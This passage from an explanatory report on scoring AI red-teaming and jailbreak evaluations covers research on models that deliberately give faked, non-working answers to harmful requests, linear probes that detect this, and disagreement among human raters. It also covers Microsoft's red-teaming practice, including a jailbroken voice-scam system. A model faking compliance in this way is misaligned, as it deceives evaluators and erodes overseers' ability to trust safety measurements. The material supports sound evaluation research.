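A target model may also deliberately give an answer that wouldn't work. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving such an answer. Many models often chose to pretend, though others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did. Models' choices varied widely even within the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

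In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to produce fakes and removed any refusals. The fakes fooled all eight scorers they tried, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT with GPT-5-mini as the judge. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to how little it flags.

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the models were being deceptive by training linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text. They first tried the probes on the bomb-themed maths problems from *The Jailbreak Tax*, where a wrong answer to a problem the model could solve is good evidence of deception. The probes separated deliberate errors from correct answers well in QwQ-32B (an F1 score of 0.96), but hardly at all in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B (0.08). They also flagged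 over 99% of the fake answers that three 32-billion-parameter models gave to harmful requests, and under 5% of ordinary answers to harmless requests.

Probes need access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use them on hosted models. The experiments also don't show how often targets fake answers in real campaigns, because the researchers either told targets they could fake answers or required them to. Evidence that targets do this unprompted is anecdotal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described responses that seemed to go along with a jailbreak but stayed within policy, which caused errors in automated scoring.

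### Choosing a criterion

HarmBench counts attempts to comply because a usefulness score would reflect a target model's ability as well as its safeguards. Suppose a weak model and a strong one each attempt to comply with 30 of 100 harmful requests, and the weak model gives 3 useful answers while the strong one gives 24. A usefulness score would make the weak model look eight times as safe, though its safeguards failed just as often. If its developer then releases a more capable version with the same safeguards, many of the useless answers may become useful. The results for Claude make this a practical concern.

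Counting attempts avoids this problem only if the scorer can recognise an attempt. A model that sincerely tries but gets the chemistry wrong has failed to protect against misuse, while one that gets it wrong on purpose has not, yet their responses may look the same.

| Question | Suitable criterion | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target decline these requests? | No refusal | A scorer that recognises refusals in any wording |
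| Do its safeguards hold, whatever its ability? | Attempt to comply | A way to exclude off-topic and faked answers |
| Could someone do more harm with its help today? | Usefulness | Expert review or checkable answers, and a comparison with a web search |
| How much ability does an attack leave intact? | Accuracy compared with an unrestricted model | Known answers and a version of the target that doesn't refuse |

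Newer scorers increasingly measure usefulness. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), for example, compares a response's accuracy and substance with a reference answer. But a collection of correct answers to harmful requests is itself dangerous, and so is a scorer that can identify which answers would work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that attackers could use such a scorer to refine their attacks, and recommends access controls. Yan and colleagues see a benefit in judges that ignore facts, since an attack guided by such a judge will improve its tone more than its content.

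### Why lay raters struggle too

Most people can see whether a response refuses or changes the subject, but far fewer can tell whether a chemical procedure would work. In one example from Panfilov and colleagues, QwQ-32B gave instructions involving two chemicals that don't exist. A reader without training in chemistry might well miss this, as the automated scorers did.

StrongREJECT's raters had an easier task, because Souly and colleagues chose requests whose answers people could readily evaluate. A judge's close agreement with those raters is therefore weak evidence that it scores technical answers accurately, since both human raters and the judge may reward confident detail on technical subjects.

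Testers can run code and check mathematical results, but for much of chemistry and biology they need specialists, whom some red teams recruit. Nikolić and colleagues point out that even a specialist who finds an answer poor can't tell whether the jailbreak made it worse or the model could never have given a better one, unless an unrestricted version of the model is available for comparison. They ask developers to give researchers access to such versions.

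## Human assessment: what people add and where they disagree

Researchers who test a scorer usually treat human labels as correct, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge $J$ can be one or more people, so the formula for a scorer's bias also applies to human judges.

### How often people agree

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend Cohen's kappa to larger groups of raters and use the same scale. Alpha can also count near misses as partial agreement, such as when one rater gives a 4 and another gives a 5 on a five-point scale.

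Ganguli and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 attacks on two versions of their largest model. Three reviewers rated the success of each attack from 0 to 4, as the attacker had done. Kappa among the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and the rest as failures, and to at most 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If 35% of ratings are successes, as in the attackers' own ratings, two raters would agree by chance on about 55% of attacks ($0.35^2 + 0.65^2$). A kappa of 0.49 then means that they agree on about 77%.

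Those raters had no definition of harm, but giving raters a written policy doesn't guarantee much better agreement. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each time trying to make it break one rule of a content policy. Two annotators then rated whether it had broken that rule. Alpha was 0.50 on their four-point scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

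Raters' agreement can also depend on which model they are rating. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses from four models on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

Alpha can be low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two raters give the same yes-or-no verdict on 95% of responses. Kappa is 0.90 if each calls half the responses harmful, but only 0.47 if each calls 5% harmful, because chance agreement is then already 90.5%. Alpha corrects for chance in a similar way, so it tends to be lower for targets that rarely produce anything harmful.

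*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covers eight model releases and reports this pattern. Its alphas were low, but scores were high on a measure less sensitive to the pattern. Most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. These disagreements would affect a success rate only if its cut-off fell between those two ratings.

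Borderline cases are harder. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset of prompts that a strong safety classifier had apparently misclassified. On 225 prompts that more than one person rated, kappa was 0.55 for a yes-or-no label. The new labels also contradicted the published ones on 27.5% of the dataset's prompts. If the classifier had disagreed with the published label each time, it was right about those prompts by the new labels. Some of a scorer's measured errors may therefore be labelling errors, although the share would be lower among ordinary prompts. (The raters judged prompts here, not responses.)

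### Raters with different backgrounds and expertise

Some of the attacks in *STAR* tried to make the chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or both. Weidinger and colleagues usually gave these conversations to annotators from the targeted group, but deliberately gave some to outsiders. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither fits, since the rate was 41% for both rules.)

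Only 17% of these conversations had both kinds of annotator, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. The annotators' written explanations suggest that the two groups also applied different standards. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and to treat a disclaimer as a sign that the chatbot had followed the rule.

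Professional experience can make a larger difference. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about safety, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. In-house safety specialists also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, only the specialists considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did.

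Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable level.

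The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could matter most, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some rated consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one described putting safety first in their work, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context. Three people can't represent a profession, but their disagreement was not due to carelessness or lack of training.

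*VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, reports much better agreement on the same subject. Practising clinicians who had calibrated their ratings with one another reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. The developers had revised the rubric by narrowing its questions and arranging them in a flow. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement when rating responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Its raters were not specialists, but they used criterion definitions written with psychologists and psychiatrists.

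A good rubric can evidently help raters agree, though the three studies used different material and measures. A narrow rubric may also settle in advance the questions that divided the psychiatrists, such as how directive a chatbot should be. If so, the clinicians' high agreement shows that they can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that they would all have chosen that rule.

### Carelessness, unclear rules and contested harms

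*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between raters. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it carelessly, which calls for training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for better wording. Or raters may hold different values, and then someone has to decide how to take them into account.

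Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but the remaining 104 still disagreed a great deal. A misunderstanding can be harder to spot, such as when a rater labels the user's request though the task is to label only the response.

Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement in *STAR*. Annotators disagreed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. They also disagreed about conversations in which the chatbot behaved well at first and gave in later, because some blamed the attacker for tricking it. A clearer policy could settle both questions, though deciding how to treat fiction also involves values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement caused by ambiguity is often hard to separate from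 disagreement about values.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or how dangerous it is, and "consentive" if people agree on both in any context. Their examples of dissentive risks include hate speech and bomb-making instructions, which some people might accept in certain contexts. Consentive risks include leaks of private information and help with phishing. Of 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 studied only dissentive risks, 19 only consentive ones and 14 both.

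The distinction helps explain why some scoring is easy. People and programs should nearly always agree on whether a chatbot revealed the café's secret ingredient, because that is a matter of fact. A possibly hateful joke is harder to score because the answer depends partly on who is judging. But Feffer and colleagues describe a spectrum, and even their consentive examples can depend on context. For instance, a company might reasonably want a sample phishing email for staff training.

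In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts designed to produce disagreement. Personalising the predictions of harm ratings significantly improved them, so the differences between raters were not pure noise.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses the same data to argue that many ratings don't reflect settled views. It cites prompts that described the same dangerous content in different words but received harm ratings 100 points apart. It also suggests that non-experts rating technical content, such as material on nuclear reactors, may be giving "non-attitudes", answers people give when they have no real opinion. Both papers could be right, because people may have stable values and still react to wording. The 100-point differences are striking examples and don't show how large the effect usually is.

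A tester can partly separate the causes of disagreement by collecting ratings again. If the same people change their verdicts on the same responses a week later, they were probably careless or had no settled view. If a disagreement disappears after the tester clarifies the rubric, its wording was probably the cause. Disagreements that remain after both steps are more likely to reflect differences in values or knowledge. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could judge whether code would work but might accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

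Oesterling and colleagues propose a method that needs no further ratings. Their program checks each text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and fits a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from the concepts present. Comparing the models for two raters shows which concepts each tends to treat as unsafe. In tests on labels from language models, the predictions were more than 80% accurate. The method can reveal that one rater objects to every mention of weapons and another doesn't, but someone still has to decide which rater is applying the policy correctly.

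### What a majority vote hides

Suppose five people rate 100 responses from each of two targets, C and D.

| | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that all five raters call harmful | 30 | 0 |
| Responses that three of the five call harmful | 0 | 30 |
| Responses that two of the five call harmful | 0 | 70 |
| Responses that nobody calls harmful | 70 | 0 |
| Success rate by majority vote | 30% | 30% |
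| Average of the five raters' own success rates | 30% | 46% |

The majority vote gives both targets a success rate of 30%, although the raters agree completely about C and are divided over every response from D. Suppose also that the same two raters flagged all 100 of D's responses because the responses insult a group that only they belong to. The success rate is 100% by their ratings and averages 10% across the other three raters.

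Averaging ratings on a scale has a similar problem. If one psychiatrist gives a response 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, which neither considers right. Jafari and colleagues call such labels "arithmetic compromises".

Larger panels make majority labels more repeatable, but the labels still leave out the minority's view. Suppose 40% of people would call a response harmful. A randomly chosen panel of three will label it harmful about 35% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first one's label. A panel of 101 will label it harmful only about 2% of the time, but the usual label of "not harmful" doesn't show that two in five people disagree.

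Weidinger and colleagues used arbitration instead. If two annotators were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments rather than simply picking a side, and they often identified the exact point in dispute, such as whether accepting a hateful premise counts as hate. This helps policy writers see what needs clarifying, but on questions of values the arbitrator's rating is only one more opinion.

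### Cost, fatigue and distress

Thorough human rating takes a long time. Raters in the DICES study spent a median of two minutes on each conversation. At that pace, each rater needed almost 12 hours for the 350 conversations, and the 104 raters whose work the researchers kept needed about 1,200 hours in total. At $20 an hour, the rate Ganguli and colleagues paid workers they hired through the freelancing site Upwork, this would cost about $24,000.

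Most projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is harder to do for automated campaigns because they produce far more text. Having three people read each of the half a million replies in DeepMind's 2022 study would take 50,000 hours and cost $1 million, at two minutes per reply and $20 an hour. Single replies are quicker to read than conversations, but even at 30 seconds each, the work would take 12,500 hours.

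Paying by the task can also encourage people to rush. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers on Mechanical Turk reused one template for many attacks, which let them finish more tasks in the same time. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour to avoid this. They also built rest and opt-out steps into the work, and limited the number of instructions in each task because people can only keep track of so many.

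Reading harmful text can be distressing, and reviewers have less control over what they see than attackers, who can choose their own topics. Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers preview each conversation and skip it. They restricted reviewing to the Upwork group and kept in regular contact with them through a chat channel that was also open to non-work topics. In a wellbeing survey, participants reported low levels of negative emotion, and some said informally that the task was fun. The survey was optional, though, so people who found the work upsetting may have been less likely to respond. The results also provide little evidence about the effects of doing this work for years.

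### Red-teaming 100 products at Microsoft

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team divides work between people and software. By October 2024, the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. It built PyRIT because there were too many products and kinds of risk to test everything by hand.

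Running the same attack many times with PyRIT also lets the team estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech or sexually explicit content. But Weidinger and colleagues found a clear difference between groups of raters on hate speech. A model judge may reliably recognise open abuse and still miss indirect insults that members of the targeted group notice.

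People decide which risks matter for a product and design attacks on the whole system. The team also asks specialists to assess responses in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical or nuclear weapons, because its own members and model judges can't always evaluate them. Weidinger and colleagues sent medical conversations to medical professionals and conversations about public affairs to fact-checkers.

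Cultural knowledge is another reason to involve people, since the same words may be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the English safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but they don't assume that this holds for languages with less training data. Translating an English rubric would also not be enough if a culture defines the harm differently.

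People can also notice harms that no rubric covers. In one operation, the team jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech recognition and speech synthesis software. The resulting system could try to scam people in spoken conversation. A scorer that looked for forbidden text might have found little wrong with any single sentence.

In another operation, team members played users in distress, for example someone who had lost a relative or said they intended to self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that only people can judge the full range of ways users might experience such conversations. Results like those from VERA-MH suggest that a model can take over part of this work once clinicians have written a narrow rubric. Deciding what belongs in the rubric remains a human task, and Microsoft was still developing its own guidelines with experts in psychology,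 sociology and medicine.

The account doesn't give the share of responses that people reviewed, the number of reviewers per response or how often they overruled an automated score. Its five case studies, which the team selected from its own operations, show that human testers found serious problems, but not how many they missed or whether a cheaper automated campaign would have found the same ones. Answering that would require testing the same product both ways and having outsiders check the results. Microsoft has since published how often its scorers agree with human labels. This makes the scoring easier to assess, but not how the team divides work between people and automated tools.

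None of the earlier case studies that Feffer and colleagues examined gave the full cost of the exercise, so outsiders could not tell whether they could afford to do the same. All of the exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues note that internal teams may have conflicts of interest and that external teams often lack the power to act on what they find.

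### People or a documented scorer as the reference

The main argument for keeping human judgment as the reference is that harm is defined by its effects on people and by rules that people make. An automated scorer can't establish that its own criterion is right. People can also revise a criterion when they meet an unforeseen case, whereas a fixed scorer will apply the old one until someone changes it.

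But human raters disagree, so a tester who uses their labels has to choose between specialists and the public, and between members of a targeted group and outsiders. These choices can change the success rate by several percentage points or more. A rater's verdict may also depend on how the text is worded. Calling such labels "ground truth" hides these choices, which is why Wan and colleagues call their own annotator's labels "one explicit reference".

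The argument for a documented automated scorer is consistency. Other teams can read its instructions, run it on the same responses and find its errors. A human panel is hard to reproduce because its members leave, get tired and change their minds. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, reports that a GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.77.

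That comparison favors the judge, because a consensus contains less random error than one person's ratings. Suppose clinicians each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and err independently. Two of them will agree on 82% of cases. The majority of three will be right 97% of the time, so a fourth, equally accurate clinician will agree with that majority on 88% of cases. A fair test would compare both the judge and an individual clinician with a consensus that excludes that clinician.

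Average agreement can also hide serious mistakes. In the validation study, the most common disagreement was that the judge rated a response as having high potential for harm when a clinician rated it as best practice. This accounted for about 46 of the 232 disagreements (19.8%). A judge that errs in this direction would rate some good responses as dangerous in every campaign.

Testers can correct for an automated scorer's repeated errors, but the correction carries over any bias in the human labels used to make it. The scorer's consistency therefore helps most where people already agree on the criterion, as with the café's secret ingredient or a narrow clinical rubric. In these cases, the scorer can do most of the routine work while people check a sample.

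For contested harms, testers can report separate success rates for different groups of raters. If a chatbot's rate for hate speech is 50% according to members of the targeted group and 41% according to outsiders, readers learn more from both figures than from an average of 45.5%. They can also see that a 3-point difference between two chatbots, measured by a fixed scorer, would be smaller than the difference a change of raters could make.
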